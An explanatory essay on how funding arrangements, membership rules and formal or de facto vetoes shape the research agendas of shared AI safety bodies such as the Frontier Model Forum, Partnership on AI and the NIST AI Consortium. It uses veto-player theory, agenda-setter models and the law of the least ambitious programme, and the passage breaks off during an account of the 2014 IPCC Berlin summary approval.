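# How Funders and Veto Holders Shape Shared AI Safety Research Bodies

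## The bodies and who pays for them

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, and how to prevent it. Companies that build these systems do much of this work internally. Some of it also happens in shared bodies, which are organisations, programmes and networks that several universities, governments, companies or charities fund, staff or run together. Sharing spreads the cost and can give outside researchers access to AI models that only a few companies own. It also gives several parties a say in what the body studies.

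Funders often want different things. Suppose three AI companies and a foundation jointly fund a laboratory whose charter commits it to finding dangerous flaws in AI models. The staff propose to test each company's newest model before release and to publish the results by name. The foundation supports this. The largest company, which supplies half the money, would prefer a study of how criminals misuse freely downloadable models, which it does not make. The smallest company will accept any project that does not name companies.

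If the laboratory runs the tests, its agenda has followed its mission. If it turns to downloadable models, the outcome is redirection, a change of agenda that one dominant sponsor imposes. If it writes a general guide to model testing that none of the four opposes, the outcome may be lowest-common-denominator drift, in which a body's work moves towards what its least willing necessary member will accept. But a general guide could also be what the field lacks, and an outsider who sees only the guide cannot tell which explanation is right. The central question about shared bodies is whether the agenda follows the mission, the largest funder or the least willing member when several funders share control.

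### Kinds of shared body

In a university programme with outside funders, the university employs the researchers, and foundations, companies or public agencies pay for some or all of the work. For example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2016 with grants from several outside funders.

Company-run forums consist of firms in one industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which began in 2023, brings together developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may form a second such body. OpenAI confirmed their plan in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the companies hope to launch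 it by early 2027.

Mixed-membership partnerships include companies, charities, campaign groups and universities. One such partnership, Partnership on AI, started in 2016 and had more than 100 member organisations by the time it published *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*.

In a government-run consortium, a public agency brings outside organisations together and sets the terms on which they take part. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards, founded one in 2023 with more than 280 organisations and now calls it the NIST AI Consortium.

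Governments have also linked their AI institutes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

These kinds overlap. Four companies and four philanthropic donors contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a pool of money for outside researchers that a company-run forum now manages.

### Forms of contribution

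The simplest arrangement is flat dues, in which every member pays the same sum towards general running costs. The Frontier Model Forum is funded by member fees, and its accounts suggest that the fees are equal. Its tax return for the year to June 2024, reproduced on the filings website Siviq, records $2 million in membership dues. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue for the next financial year at $3 million. The Forum had four founding companies and later had six on its board, so both totals are consistent with a fee of $500,000 each. This figure is inferred from the totals, as neither document lists the fee per company. Equal dues leave no member as the largest funder, but if six companies pay equally, the departure of one still removes about 17% of the income.

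Matched funding makes one contribution depend on another. A government might promise one pound for every pound that companies put in. A company that then withdraws £1 million takes £2 million out of the budget, which gives it more bargaining power than its own payment alone would. The government has similar power, since companies may lose their reason to give if it withdraws.

Voluntary grants come from donors who choose how much to give and when, and who need not join anything. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the AI Safety Fund this way from late 2023, alongside the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum describes the fund as a $12 million initiative, which is four times the Forum's operating revenue for 2025. A first round of grants sent $4 million to 12 recipients,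 and a second sent more than $5.2 million to 11. Pooling the money ties each donor less closely to any single project, at least when someone other than the donors picks the projects.

An earmark is a condition that ties a contribution to a chosen project or subject. A foundation that cares about biological weapons, for example, can pay only for tests of whether AI models help people to make them. The body gets work done that it could not otherwise afford, and the foundation influences the agenda without needing a seat on the board. Some bodies restrict earmarks. Under the funding rules in Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, "primary corporate funding" always counts as general support and is never earmarked, so that companies do not gain undue influence over particular programmes. The rule as worded covers companies' main contributions but does not mention foundations, whose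 grants could shape a programme just as much. Even without earmarks, a company can review the past year's work before deciding whether to give again.

Instead of money, or in addition to it, members may lend staff, donate computing power, share data or let testers use an unreleased model. The NIST consortium runs largely on such contributions. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, it is open to organisations that can offer expertise, products, data or models. These contributions are hard to price, so it is hard to compare what members put in. Some are also hard to replace. Money from one donor can replace money from another, and a laboratory can buy computing power from several suppliers, but only the developer of an unreleased model can let anyone test it.

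That asymmetry can create a de facto veto, a power to block that comes from supplying money, data or model access a body cannot do without. A veto player is a person or organisation whose agreement a body needs before it can change what it does. Some veto players get their power from the bylaws, but an outsider can find the others only by asking which contributions the work could not survive losing.

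### Where an agenda is set

Six decisions determine what a shared body studies: its founding scope, membership, annual plan, choice of projects, approval of publications and renewal of funds. A party with no power over one of these decisions may have considerable power over another.

A body's founding scope excludes some subjects before anyone proposes them. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on serious risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. A proposal to study how AI affects wages would fall outside that focus, even if members supported it. Scope can also change after founding. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from its consortium's name and widened the goals to include AI innovation, adoption and the promotion of US technology. The government institutes made a similar change to their network, which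 they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By the time the British member, the AI Security Institute, published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they had renamed the network and turned to the science of evaluation, the testing of what AI models can do.

Membership rules determine who can object from inside a research body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. They must also disclose guidelines for managing the models' risks and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. The first requirement excludes universities and campaign groups, so every member has a commercial stake in the models that the Forum studies. Partnership on AI admits a far wider range of organisations, but its board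 must approve each one. NIST screens applicants and then admits those with complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. Restrictive membership makes agreement easier because the members resemble one another, but it also means that no member may want research that would be awkward for all of them.

The annual plan, or a multi-year strategy in its place, turns a broad scope into subjects with staff and budgets. Boards usually have the power to set this plan, so it matters whom the funders send to them. Of the six company representatives whom the Frontier Model Forum lists on its board, four have "policy" or "global affairs" in their job titles. People in such posts know what regulators want and what would embarrass their employer, and they may weigh a research plan differently from a laboratory scientist, though their titles alone do not show that they do. In the institute network,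 members make the equivalent decision at a meeting. The AI Security Institute expected them to agree priorities for the next phase at the India AI Impact Summit. The network had completed its first guidance document on best practice by July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

A shared research body can separate its funders from the people who choose its projects. At Partnership on AI, the directors approve the overall research framework but do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. This is a partial firewall. A full firewall keeps funders from choosing research, reviewing it or approving its publication. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the AI Safety Fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took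 over, and in November the Forum awarded the second round of grants. Four of the fund's donors are the Forum's founding members, so the change brought the companies' own association closer to the choice of projects, although no funder had demanded it.

A funder who loses an argument over a project may get another chance to influence it when its publications need approval. There are good reasons to withhold some AI safety research. One grantee of the AI Safety Fund built a set of about 1,000 prompts for testing whether AI models assist with bacterial weapons, and the work had to go through an information hazard review, which checks whether publication would help an attacker, before release. But reviewers who can withhold dangerous findings can also withhold embarrassing ones, unless the rules limit them to judging the danger. Control can also extend to what members say about the body itself.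 NIST gives consortium members a fixed statement about their participation, tells them to add nothing to it in public, and asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance. These publicity rules do not by themselves give NIST a veto over a member's own research.

Finally, a contributor with no vote anywhere else can still influence a body when its funding comes up for renewal. That influence depends heavily on the length of the commitment. Members of the Frontier Model Forum promise at least three years of financial support, whereas companies in Partnership on AI contribute each year. A yearly decision gives a dissatisfied company more occasions to attach conditions or stop paying. Even without a threat, staff who know that a renewal is due in the spring may drop a contentious project in the autumn, with no record of the reason in any minutes.

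### Legal form, control and exit

The legal form of a body affects whom its leaders are supposed to serve. Partnership on AI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code and must pursue public purposes. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) confirms that it still depends on donations from philanthropies and companies. The Frontier Model Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), which covers business leagues and trade associations that advance the common interests of a line of business. The Forum's mission is public safety, and it does not lobby, but its legal form allows its board of company representatives to consider the companies' common interests. NIST's consortium is not a separate company or charity. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement with the agency, under which a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and facilities with outside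 partners but cannot pay them.

University programmes are hard to compare in this way. Most are not separate legal entities, so the university signs each grant agreement, and the terms can differ from one funder to the next.

| Body | Legal form | Funders | Final decision-maker | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | US business league, 501(c)(6) | Member companies, through fees | Board; each member company appoints one director | No procedure in the membership terms; members commit to at least three years of funding |
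| Partnership on AI | US charity, 501(c)(3) | Philanthropies and companies | Board with equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, for strategy only | No procedure in the governance terms; companies contribute yearly |
| NIST AI Consortium | Research agreements between NIST and each member | US government; members contribute in kind | NIST | No procedure in the public FAQs; the signed agreement governs |
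| Institute network | Network of government institutes | Member governments, each paying for its own institute | No decision rule in the network's public account; the UK coordinates in 2026 | No procedure in the same account |

The last column has the least information. All four bodies explain publicly how an organisation joins or who belongs, but none explains publicly how a member leaves. Bylaws and signed agreements may well contain the missing rules. The gap makes these bodies harder to judge from outside, because the strength of a member's threat to leave depends on the terms of leaving. A company two years into a three-year funding promise has less leverage than one whose next contribution is due in a month.

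Members sometimes have to decide whether to stay when a body changes. After the 2026 change of scope, NIST did not make existing members reapply, but it required them to sign an amendment accepting the new terms. An organisation that had joined for the safety work could sign, or refuse and risk its place. More than 280 organisations had taken part, so few could have expected a refusal to change NIST's decision. In a network of ten, a government that disliked a new programme would have more influence, and it could show its displeasure by sending fewer staff rather than resigning.

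## How a veto limits what a body can decide

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of veto players to compare national governments. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) applies the term to groups as well as individuals. The US president and the two houses of Congress are veto players because the constitution requires their agreement to new laws. Parties in a coalition government are usually veto players too, because the coalition depends on them. The same reasoning applies to companies, universities and governments that share control of a research programme.

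The theory starts from the status quo, the policy that stays in force if nothing new is agreed. The winset is the set of proposals that would pass because enough members prefer them to the status quo. The core is the set of positions that, once in force, no permitted majority can replace. Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure how open a system is to change. A small winset allows only small changes, and members may not bother with those if negotiation takes time and money.

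### A budget with three members

Suppose a company, a government and a university jointly run a research body and must decide what percentage of its budget goes to research on severe risks, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. The company's ideal is 10%, the government's 40% and the university's 70%. Of any two figures, each member prefers the one closer to its ideal. The body currently spends 20%, and will continue to do so unless the members agree on a different figure.

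Under a unanimity rule, all three are veto players. The company prefers anything between 0% and 20% to the current 20%. The government prefers anything between 20% and 60%, because 60% is as far above its ideal as 20% is below it. The university prefers anything above 20%. No figure is better than 20% for all three, so the winset is empty and spending stays at 20%. Spending would also stay where it was from any other starting point between 10% and 70%, a range called the core, because the company would oppose an increase and the university would oppose a cut.

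Now suppose the body is new and spends nothing on severe risks. All three members want some increase. The company prefers any figure between 0% and 20% to zero, and the other two would accept those figures and much higher ones, so the winset runs from 0% to 20%. At exactly 20% the company is indifferent, because 0% and 20% are equally far from its ideal.

If the founders had started at 60%, the university could block any cut, even though the company and the government both wanted one. Unanimity protects an ambitious starting point as firmly as a modest one. Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious programme", under which the least willing party limits what a group can do, therefore fits a body that starts low better than one that starts high. Tsebelis takes no side on whether stability is desirable. Whether people want the status quo to be hard to change depends on whether they like it.

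If two votes out of three are enough, no single member has a veto. If spending is at 20%, the government and the university can raise it to anything below 60%. If it is at 60%, the company and the government can cut it to anything above 20%. The core therefore shrinks from a range of 60 points to the government's ideal of 40%, which is secure because the government and one other member will oppose any move away from it.

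Even that figure is secure only while the members vote on one issue. Suppose they must also decide what share of the findings to publish. Tsebelis shows that with three members and two issues, every status quo can be defeated by some majority unless the members' ideal outcomes lie on a straight line. The member who lost the last vote can offer one of the winners a new package. Under unanimity, the outcomes that cannot be defeated, called the core, form a triangle with the three ideal outcomes at its corners.

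### Number, distance and cohesion

Adding a veto player cannot enlarge the winset, because a proposal must satisfy the new player as well as everyone else. Suppose a second company joins the new body with a veto and an ideal of 5%. It will refuse anything above 10%, so the winset shrinks from 0–20% to 0–10%.

But some vetoes add no constraint. If the company and the university already have vetoes, a veto for the government makes no difference, whatever the status quo, because the government, at 40, prefers any change that the members at 10 and 70 both prefer. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, proves this "absorption rule" for any number of issues. Suppose every existing veto player prefers a proposal to the status quo and a newcomer does not. With two issues, the points equally far from the proposal and the status quo form a straight line. The existing players'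 ideals are all on the proposal's side of this line and the newcomer's is not, so the newcomer's ideal cannot lie among theirs. A newcomer whose ideal does lie among theirs therefore adds no constraint.

Counting vetoes can therefore mislead. A board of 12 members who all want between 30% and 40% has a much smaller core than a board of two members who want 10% and 70%. Absorption can also end when a member leaves. If the company left the three-member body, the government would become the member who wanted least, and its veto would start to limit what the body could decide.

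The core widens as veto players' ideals move further apart. If the company's ideal fell from 10% to 5%, the core would run from 5% to 70%, and the winset from zero would halve. If the university's ideal rose from 70% to 90%, the core would also widen, but a body starting from zero would have the same options as before, because the company sets the limit there. An outsider who wants to know what a body can do next will usually learn most by studying the member closest to the status quo.

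When a member is itself a group, such as a government with several ministries, and decides by simple majority on several issues, unity makes change harder. This is because a divided group contains several possible majorities, and a proposal needs to win over only one of them. Tsebelis measures division by the radius *r* of the group's "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line that has a majority of the group on each side, counting members on the line as part of both sides. If the status quo lies at distance *d* from the centre of the yolk, everything the group could accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. A single person has an *r* of zero, so when *d* is 30, the limit is 30 for a single person and 34 for a group with an *r* of 2.

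When a group needs more than a simple majority, it can make changes more easily if its members want similar things. Suppose five ministries set the government's position, which is currently zero, and any change needs at least four votes. If their preferred positions are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the fourth vote has to come from the ministry at 30, which prefers zero to anything above 60. If their preferred positions are 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42, the fourth vote comes from the ministry at 39, and the limit rises to 78.

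Some bodies require a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so absences raise the share of those present who must agree. Tsebelis calculates that a decision needs three-quarters of those present if a third of the members are absent, and all of them if half are absent. A board of busy executives could unintentionally give its regular attenders a veto this way.

### Who makes the proposal

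The winset contains every proposal that could pass. Which one passes depends on the agenda setter, who decides which proposals the others can accept or reject. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget to local voters. If the voters reject it, a fallback budget set by law applies. Because the voters cannot amend the proposal, the official can ask for the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

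In the three-member body, the choice of agenda setter has these effects when spending starts at zero:

| Who proposes | Result if all three must agree | Result if two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 10% | 10% |
| Government | Just under 20% | 40% |
| University | Just under 20% | 70% |

Under unanimity, the company can propose its ideal of 10%, which the others will accept because they prefer it to zero. If the university makes the proposal, it has to stop just short of the company's limit. If two votes are enough, the university needs only the government, which prefers 70% to zero because 70% is 30 points from its ideal and zero is 40 points away. Control of the agenda can then shift the outcome by up to 60 percentage points, compared with 10 under unanimity. Who drafts the proposal makes no difference when the winset is empty, and Tsebelis (2002) concludes more generally in *Veto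 Players* that the agenda setter matters less as change becomes harder.

A bad fallback helps the agenda setter. If the university drafts the plan under unanimity, it can get almost 20% when the fallback is zero but only about 12% when the fallback is 8%, because the company then has less to gain from a deal. Romer and Rosenthal used this result to question "zero-base" budgeting, a proposal before the US Congress to make programmes regularly justify their whole budgets afresh. They warned that the proposal, which was meant to cut waste, could leave agencies with more money, since legislators would rather approve a generous budget than let an important programme drop to nothing. Whoever drafts the annual plan has the same advantage in a research body whose programmes lapse unless the members renew them.

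The model assumes a single vote, no vote trading, and an agenda setter who knows what everyone wants. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". A research board can usually send a draft back, so the drafter has less power than the table suggests.

Vetoes can also give power to people who have no vote. Tsebelis argues that courts and civil servants gain freedom when there are many veto players, because those players cannot agree to overrule them. Suppose the director of the research body interprets "severe risk" broadly, and actual spending rises from 20% to 30%. The company objects, but if 30% has become the status quo, it cannot reverse the change under unanimity, because the government and the university prefer the higher figure. Members who foresee this may write detailed rules at the start, if they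 can agree on them.

### Leaving as a veto

Some vetoes do not appear in the written rules. Before 1987 the European Community's treaties allowed its governments to take some decisions by qualified majority, but under an informal understanding called the Luxembourg compromise they normally waited for unanimity. Tsebelis also describes coalition parties whose votes the government does not need to pass a particular law, but whose objections it cannot ignore if it wants to keep the coalition.

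In a jointly funded body, a member's power to block decisions often comes from its ability to leave. Suppose the three-member body has £10 million a year, half of it from the company, and spends 20%, or £2 million, on severe risks. Decisions need two votes out of three, so the government and the university can double the share to 40%. If the company then leaves, the budget falls to £5 million, and 40% of that is still £2 million. Spending on severe risks has not increased, and the money for everything else has fallen from £8 million to £3 million.

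More generally, if the departing member supplies a fraction *s* of the income and the current share for severe risks is *q*, the others must raise that share above *q*/(1 − *s*) to increase the money for those risks. With a current share of 20%, if the company supplies a tenth of the income, the others must raise the share above about 22%, so the company's threat to leave hardly matters. If it supplies two-thirds, they must raise the share above 60%, which is more than the government and the university could pass together from that starting point.

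This is how a de facto veto works. The rules don't let the company stop the increase, but members who do the arithmetic may never propose it. The effect is stronger under matched funding, and strongest when the work depends on access to the company's unreleased model, because money can't replace that access.

However, the threat to leave has to be believable. If a company stays after losing the vote, 60% of the budget still goes to other work, some of which it may value. It may also want to show regulators or customers that it supports outside research. If leaving would hurt the company more than an unwelcome programme would, the other members can ignore the threat. An observer who knows only how much each member pays will therefore overestimate a large funder's power when the funder and the body need each other equally.

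### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

Since vetoes can block useful work, founders have to decide how much agreement to require. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this choice in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes they would be on. As the rule requires more people to agree, that person expects less harm from decisions that others impose, with none under unanimity, but more time and effort spent reaching agreement. The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

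Suppose a member of a ten-member research body expects these yearly costs:

| Votes needed | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £50,000 | £10,000 | £60,000 |
| 7 | £15,000 | £20,000 | £35,000 |
| 10 | £0 | £90,000 | £90,000 |

Of these three rules, the member should choose the one requiring seven votes. The figures are invented, but the steep rise at the end reflects an important part of the argument. When seven votes are enough, the others can leave out a member who demands too much and turn to someone else. When all ten are necessary, no member's consent can be replaced. Each member then has a reason to become a holdout, refusing or delaying agreement to gain better terms. In a large group, Buchanan and Tullock expect this bargaining to take so much time and effort that agreement would normally be almost impossible. A later chapter, *The Costs of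 Decision-Making*, treats that time and effort as the only rational economic justification for deciding by less than unanimity.

The best rule also depends on what is at stake. When a decision could take away someone's property, that person's expected harm stays high unless nearly everyone must agree, so they may rationally refuse any weaker rule. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of planning rules that may require nearly all the neighbours to consent before a plot's permitted use changes. Similarly, an AI company might accept a majority vote on which subjects to study but insist on a veto over releasing confidential details about its models.

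The analysis fits shared research bodies imperfectly. It assumes that whoever chooses the voting rule does not know who will win future votes, but a large AI company joining a safety body can often guess which proposals it will dislike. The company may demand a veto because it expects to be in the minority, even if a looser rule would serve the group better.

### The case for vetoes

Such a company may not join unless it gets its veto. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics (AMSE 2019) summarises Antonin Macé and Rafael Treibich's model of this problem in international organisations. In the model, countries can ignore a joint decision and act alone, so the best voting rule has to give each a reason to comply. It gives extra voting weight to countries that might not comply, and a veto to those that would never carry out a decision against their interests. Countries that will comply anyway need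 no special treatment. The standard example is the United Nations, where the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China made a Security Council veto a condition of taking part in 1945.

Vetoes can protect weak members as well as strong ones. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that powerful states offer vetoes and exit clauses to persuade weaker states to join. They found that the two safeguards tend to replace each other. Exit clauses appear in 41% of founding treaties that require unanimity, 57% of those with majority voting and one vote per state, and 77% of those that give some states more votes than others. When governments designed the International Monetary Fund in 1944, an adviser to the US State Department argued that the right of small countries to withdraw "acts as a brake"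 on the larger voting powers.

Daßler and colleagues report that vetoes have helped keep dissatisfied states inside organisations and encouraged discussion among members, and that exit clauses have not made withdrawal more likely. But they also report that powerful states in decline increasingly use vetoes and exit clauses to extort concessions or sabotage an organisation's work. Safeguards written for weak members are also available to strong ones, who can do more damage with them. An AI safety body loses little when a small university leaves, unless it needs that university's expertise or reputation.

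Whether a veto is worth granting depends on what the member contributes. Suppose the company will join the £10 million body only with a veto, and spending on severe risks starts at zero. If the company joins, that spending must stay below £2 million. Without it, the government and the university have £5 million between them, and will spend £2 million to £3.5 million on severe risks if they settle anywhere between their ideals of 40% and 70%. Granting the veto would then reduce spending on severe risks, though it would leave more for everything else. If the company supplied 80% of the money, the others could spend at most £1.4 million on severe risks without it, and the veto could be worth granting. It could also be worth granting if only the company could provide the models under study.

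### How well the theory holds up

The Single European Act of 1987, the best-known change in Europe's voting rules, fits the theory. It brought qualified majority voting into real use, and Tsebelis notes that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and the single market was complete within five years. But the governments adopted the new rule partly because they wanted a single market, so that goal, rather than the rule, may explain some of the change.

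Tsebelis also studied labour laws in 16 European countries and found that governments passed fewer important laws when their veto players were further apart ideologically. The political scientist Steffen Ganghof doubts that this shows much. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003), he points out that the most divided governments passed only about one law fewer than single-party governments, and that the result is not statistically significant if four exceptional governments are excluded. The study also relied on rough expert ratings of parties from left to right. Ganghof argues that if the prediction had failed, researchers would probably have blamed the ratings and kept the theory, so the prediction's success is only weak evidence for the theory.

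Ganghof identifies three difficulties that any use of the theory has to overcome, one of which is working out who the veto players are. When a powerful government makes concessions, researchers can always split it into factions and call each one a veto player. Identifying the veto players is especially hard in shared AI bodies. The public account of the international network of AI institutes gives no decision rule, so an outsider cannot list even the formal veto players.

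It is also hard to find out what the players want. If an observer infers that a company wants a low share because it voted against a 40% share, explaining the vote by that preference is circular. Evidence from before the vote, such as the research the company pays for on its own, would be better.

Preferences can also change while the voting rules stay the same. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other countries followed, and Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found smaller cuts where governments had more than one veto player. Ganghof replies that the American reform changed finance ministers' beliefs about the effects of high tax rates, and that this brought the preferences of veto players within countries closer together. In the research body, a serious AI accident might raise the company's ideal from 10% to 30%. Every member would keep its veto, but spending that had been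 stuck at 20% could then rise to anything below 40%.

The same veto may have different effects depending on what its holder gains by using it. In Australia, small parties have often held the deciding votes in the Senate. They have no prospect of forming a government, so they have little to gain from blocking the government, whereas a large opposition party might benefit from its failure. Likewise, a foundation and a rival AI company could hold identical vetoes over a research plan and use them very differently.

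Ganghof proposes a "sacrifice ratio" to describe such differences. The ratio is the largest gap a member will tolerate between its ideal and a new policy, divided by the gap between its ideal and the status quo. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of one, which means that members accept any improvement, however small. Suppose instead that the university fears a token programme will damage its reputation, and has a ratio of 0.6. If the status quo is zero, it will tolerate a gap of at most 42 points from its ideal of 70%, so it rejects anything below 28%. The company rejects anything above 20%, so the two are deadlocked, although both would like to spend more than zero. A member with a ratio above one will accept some policies that it likes less than the status quo. If the company values its membership enough to have a ratio of 1.5, it will accept up to 25% even when the status quo is 20%.

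Side payments are a more basic problem for the theory. In the original example, a rise from 20% to 40% moves the result 20 points closer to the government's and the university's ideals, and 20 points further from the company's. If each point is worth £50,000 to every member, the company loses £1 million and the others gain £2 million between them. They could pay the company £1.5 million to agree, and all three would be better off. They could also offer access to government computers or support for a project the company wants. Tsebelis excludes such deals because they could make almost any outcome acceptable. Ganghof adds that even a large number of veto players could easily agree on change if they cared about different issues.

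The theory is therefore most reliable where members cannot easily compensate one another. A strict budget rule, a legal limit on payments or a lack of trust can make compensation difficult. The risk of exaggeration can too, because a company that expects compensation has a reason to overstate its losses.

Repeated dealings make trades easier, because members can return a favour the next year. They can also make members refuse offers they would accept if there were only one vote. Suppose spending on severe risks starts at zero under unanimity, and the company proposes 10%. If the university accepts, spending will stay at 10%, because that is inside the core. If it refuses for a year and the company then agrees to almost 20%, the university is 70 points from its ideal in the first year and about 50 points away in later years, instead of 60 points away every year. By the third year, its total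 distance from its ideal is smaller than if it had accepted.

But when both members have a veto, the one that can live with the status quo can wait, and here that is the company. Zero and 20% are both 10 points from its ideal, so another year of deadlock is no worse for it than conceding, and it has little reason to concede. The university is 70 points from its ideal under the status quo, so it loses far more with each year of deadlock.

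## Lowest-common-denominator drift and how to detect it

The claim that joint work goes only as far as its least willing participant will accept draws heavily on the work of Arild Underdal, a political scientist who studied how governments manage fishing in the North-East Atlantic. His "law of the least ambitious programme" (1980) holds that "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

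*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) sets out the only conditions under which the law applies. All the significant parties must agree before anything happens, and each must act rationally, care only about its own gains, and judge the measure separately from other business. Underdal also implicitly assumed that each party goes its own way if the talks fail.

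Suppose three AI companies negotiate a common rule on how long to test a new model before release. The longest periods they would accept are two, six and ten weeks. A ten-week rule fails because two companies refuse it, and a six-week rule fails because one does. Only a rule of two weeks or less gets all three signatures.

In 1998 Underdal added that only a party the others cannot do without has this power. If a six-week rule is worth having without the two-week company, the other two can sign it alone. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force without the United States.

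### The joint-decision trap

Underdal's law is about agreements that have not yet been made, while the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf studied what happens to agreements over time. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), he examined programmes that West Germany's federal government ran jointly with the country's eleven states, and found the same pattern in the European Community.

The trap occurs only when central decisions depend directly on the member governments and those governments must agree unanimously or nearly so. When members set up a joint programme, any government that expects to lose can stay out or demand compensation, so the first policy tends to benefit everyone. As circumstances change, that policy fits them less well, but a single member that still gains from it can block a replacement. Members may also be unable to solve the problem alone, because they have given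 up the power to act separately and would lose too much by leaving.

West German regional aid followed this course. In the early 1970s the governments agreed on economic criteria for subsidising poorer areas, most of them along the eastern border. After the recession of 1974, unemployment in some old industrial regions rose well above the level in many subsidised rural areas. The governments could not agree to move the money, so the old subsidies continued and the federal government had to pay for extra programmes for regions that depended on cars, steel or shipbuilding. The regions ended up using subsidies to compete for firms, which the original programme was meant to stop.

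A national education plan failed differently. Its early drafts were ambitious, but it needed the consent of nine of the eleven state premiers. The negotiators kept weakening it while public enthusiasm and money ran out, and they abandoned it in 1982. Officials in other fields took this as a warning and began to seek near-unanimity even where the law allowed a majority to decide.

When members bargain, each compares an offer with what it already receives. Scharpf thought they could escape the trap by treating the decision as a shared problem instead. They would first settle how to share costs and benefits, and then look for the best way to reach a common goal. This takes trust, and Scharpf expected groups to slip back into bargaining when they disagreed about goals or thought the shares unfair.

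### Getting above the minimum

In a database of international environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules used in practice. Even so, groups have several ways to go further than their least willing member would like.

One remedy for lowest-common-denominator drift is to change the voting rule. In the late 1980s, European governments could not agree unanimously on exhaust standards that would require catalytic converters in small cars. They adopted an ambitious standard after majority voting replaced unanimity, although other factors also helped.

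Side payments can work while unanimity stays in force. Britain was the least willing member in negotiations over a European directive on pollution from large power plants. The other governments isolated it by compensating its allies. Britain still had its veto, but it no longer wanted to be the only government using it, and it eventually made concessions.

Members can also link issues, and the resulting deals can be both ambitious and wasteful. West Germany accepted the European Community's expensive farm policy in exchange for a common market in industrial goods, which favoured its exporters. That deal went far beyond the minimum, but by most accounts it was not good policy. By 1984, farm price support took 65% of the Community's spending and was producing large surpluses.

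Members can also take on different obligations. In the example of the three AI companies, each tests for two weeks under a uniform rule, or six weeks in total. If each commits to its own limit, the total is 18 weeks. But the gain disappears if the companies with higher limits will test for longer only when their rivals do. Unequal terms are also hard to revise. Scharpf writes that West Germany accepted a large share of the Community's costs because it gained most from the industrial market. Britain thought the same rules treated it unfairly, and won a partial adjustment only when it threatened to leave and the farm budget was close to bankruptcy.

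A group can instead leave out reluctant parties from the start. In *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, Victor (2006) recommends fewer participants in key climate agreements, with membership tailored to the countries that matter most. This works only if the remaining members can do without the excluded parties, so an AI safety body could not exclude companies whose unreleased models it has to test.

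The order of votes can matter even when the members and their veto stay the same. Suppose the company, government and university in the earlier budget example start from zero spending on severe risks. The company proposes 10% and the university 18%, and all three prefer either plan to zero. If they vote on the 18% plan first, the company can veto it, knowing that the others will then accept 10%. If they vote on the 10% plan first, the university can veto it and get 18%. In either case, the plan voted on last is adopted, as long as nobody can reopen the question.

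A unanimity rule can also block the least ambitious proposal. At a European conference in 1996–97, Britain led a group of governments that wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. Treaty changes needed every government's consent, so the court kept its powers.

### The Berlin summary of 2014

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses published research, lets outsiders measure what a unanimity rule removes. Its volunteer authors write a long report, which governments accept as a whole. The authors also draft a short summary for policymakers, and governments must agree on every line of it. Outsiders can compare the draft summary with the approved version, and both with the full report.

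In April 2014, representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary from Working Group III, which covers ways to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The summary condensed more than 2,000 pages into 33. The fullest account of the meeting is *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks.

One dispute concerned the authors' use of the World Bank's four income groups to show whose emissions were growing. The authors said income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. Opponents replied that grouping countries by income at one moment biased the results and ignored past emissions. They also feared that the groups would influence negotiations on the next climate treaty. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reports that David Victor, one of the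 report's authors, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors.

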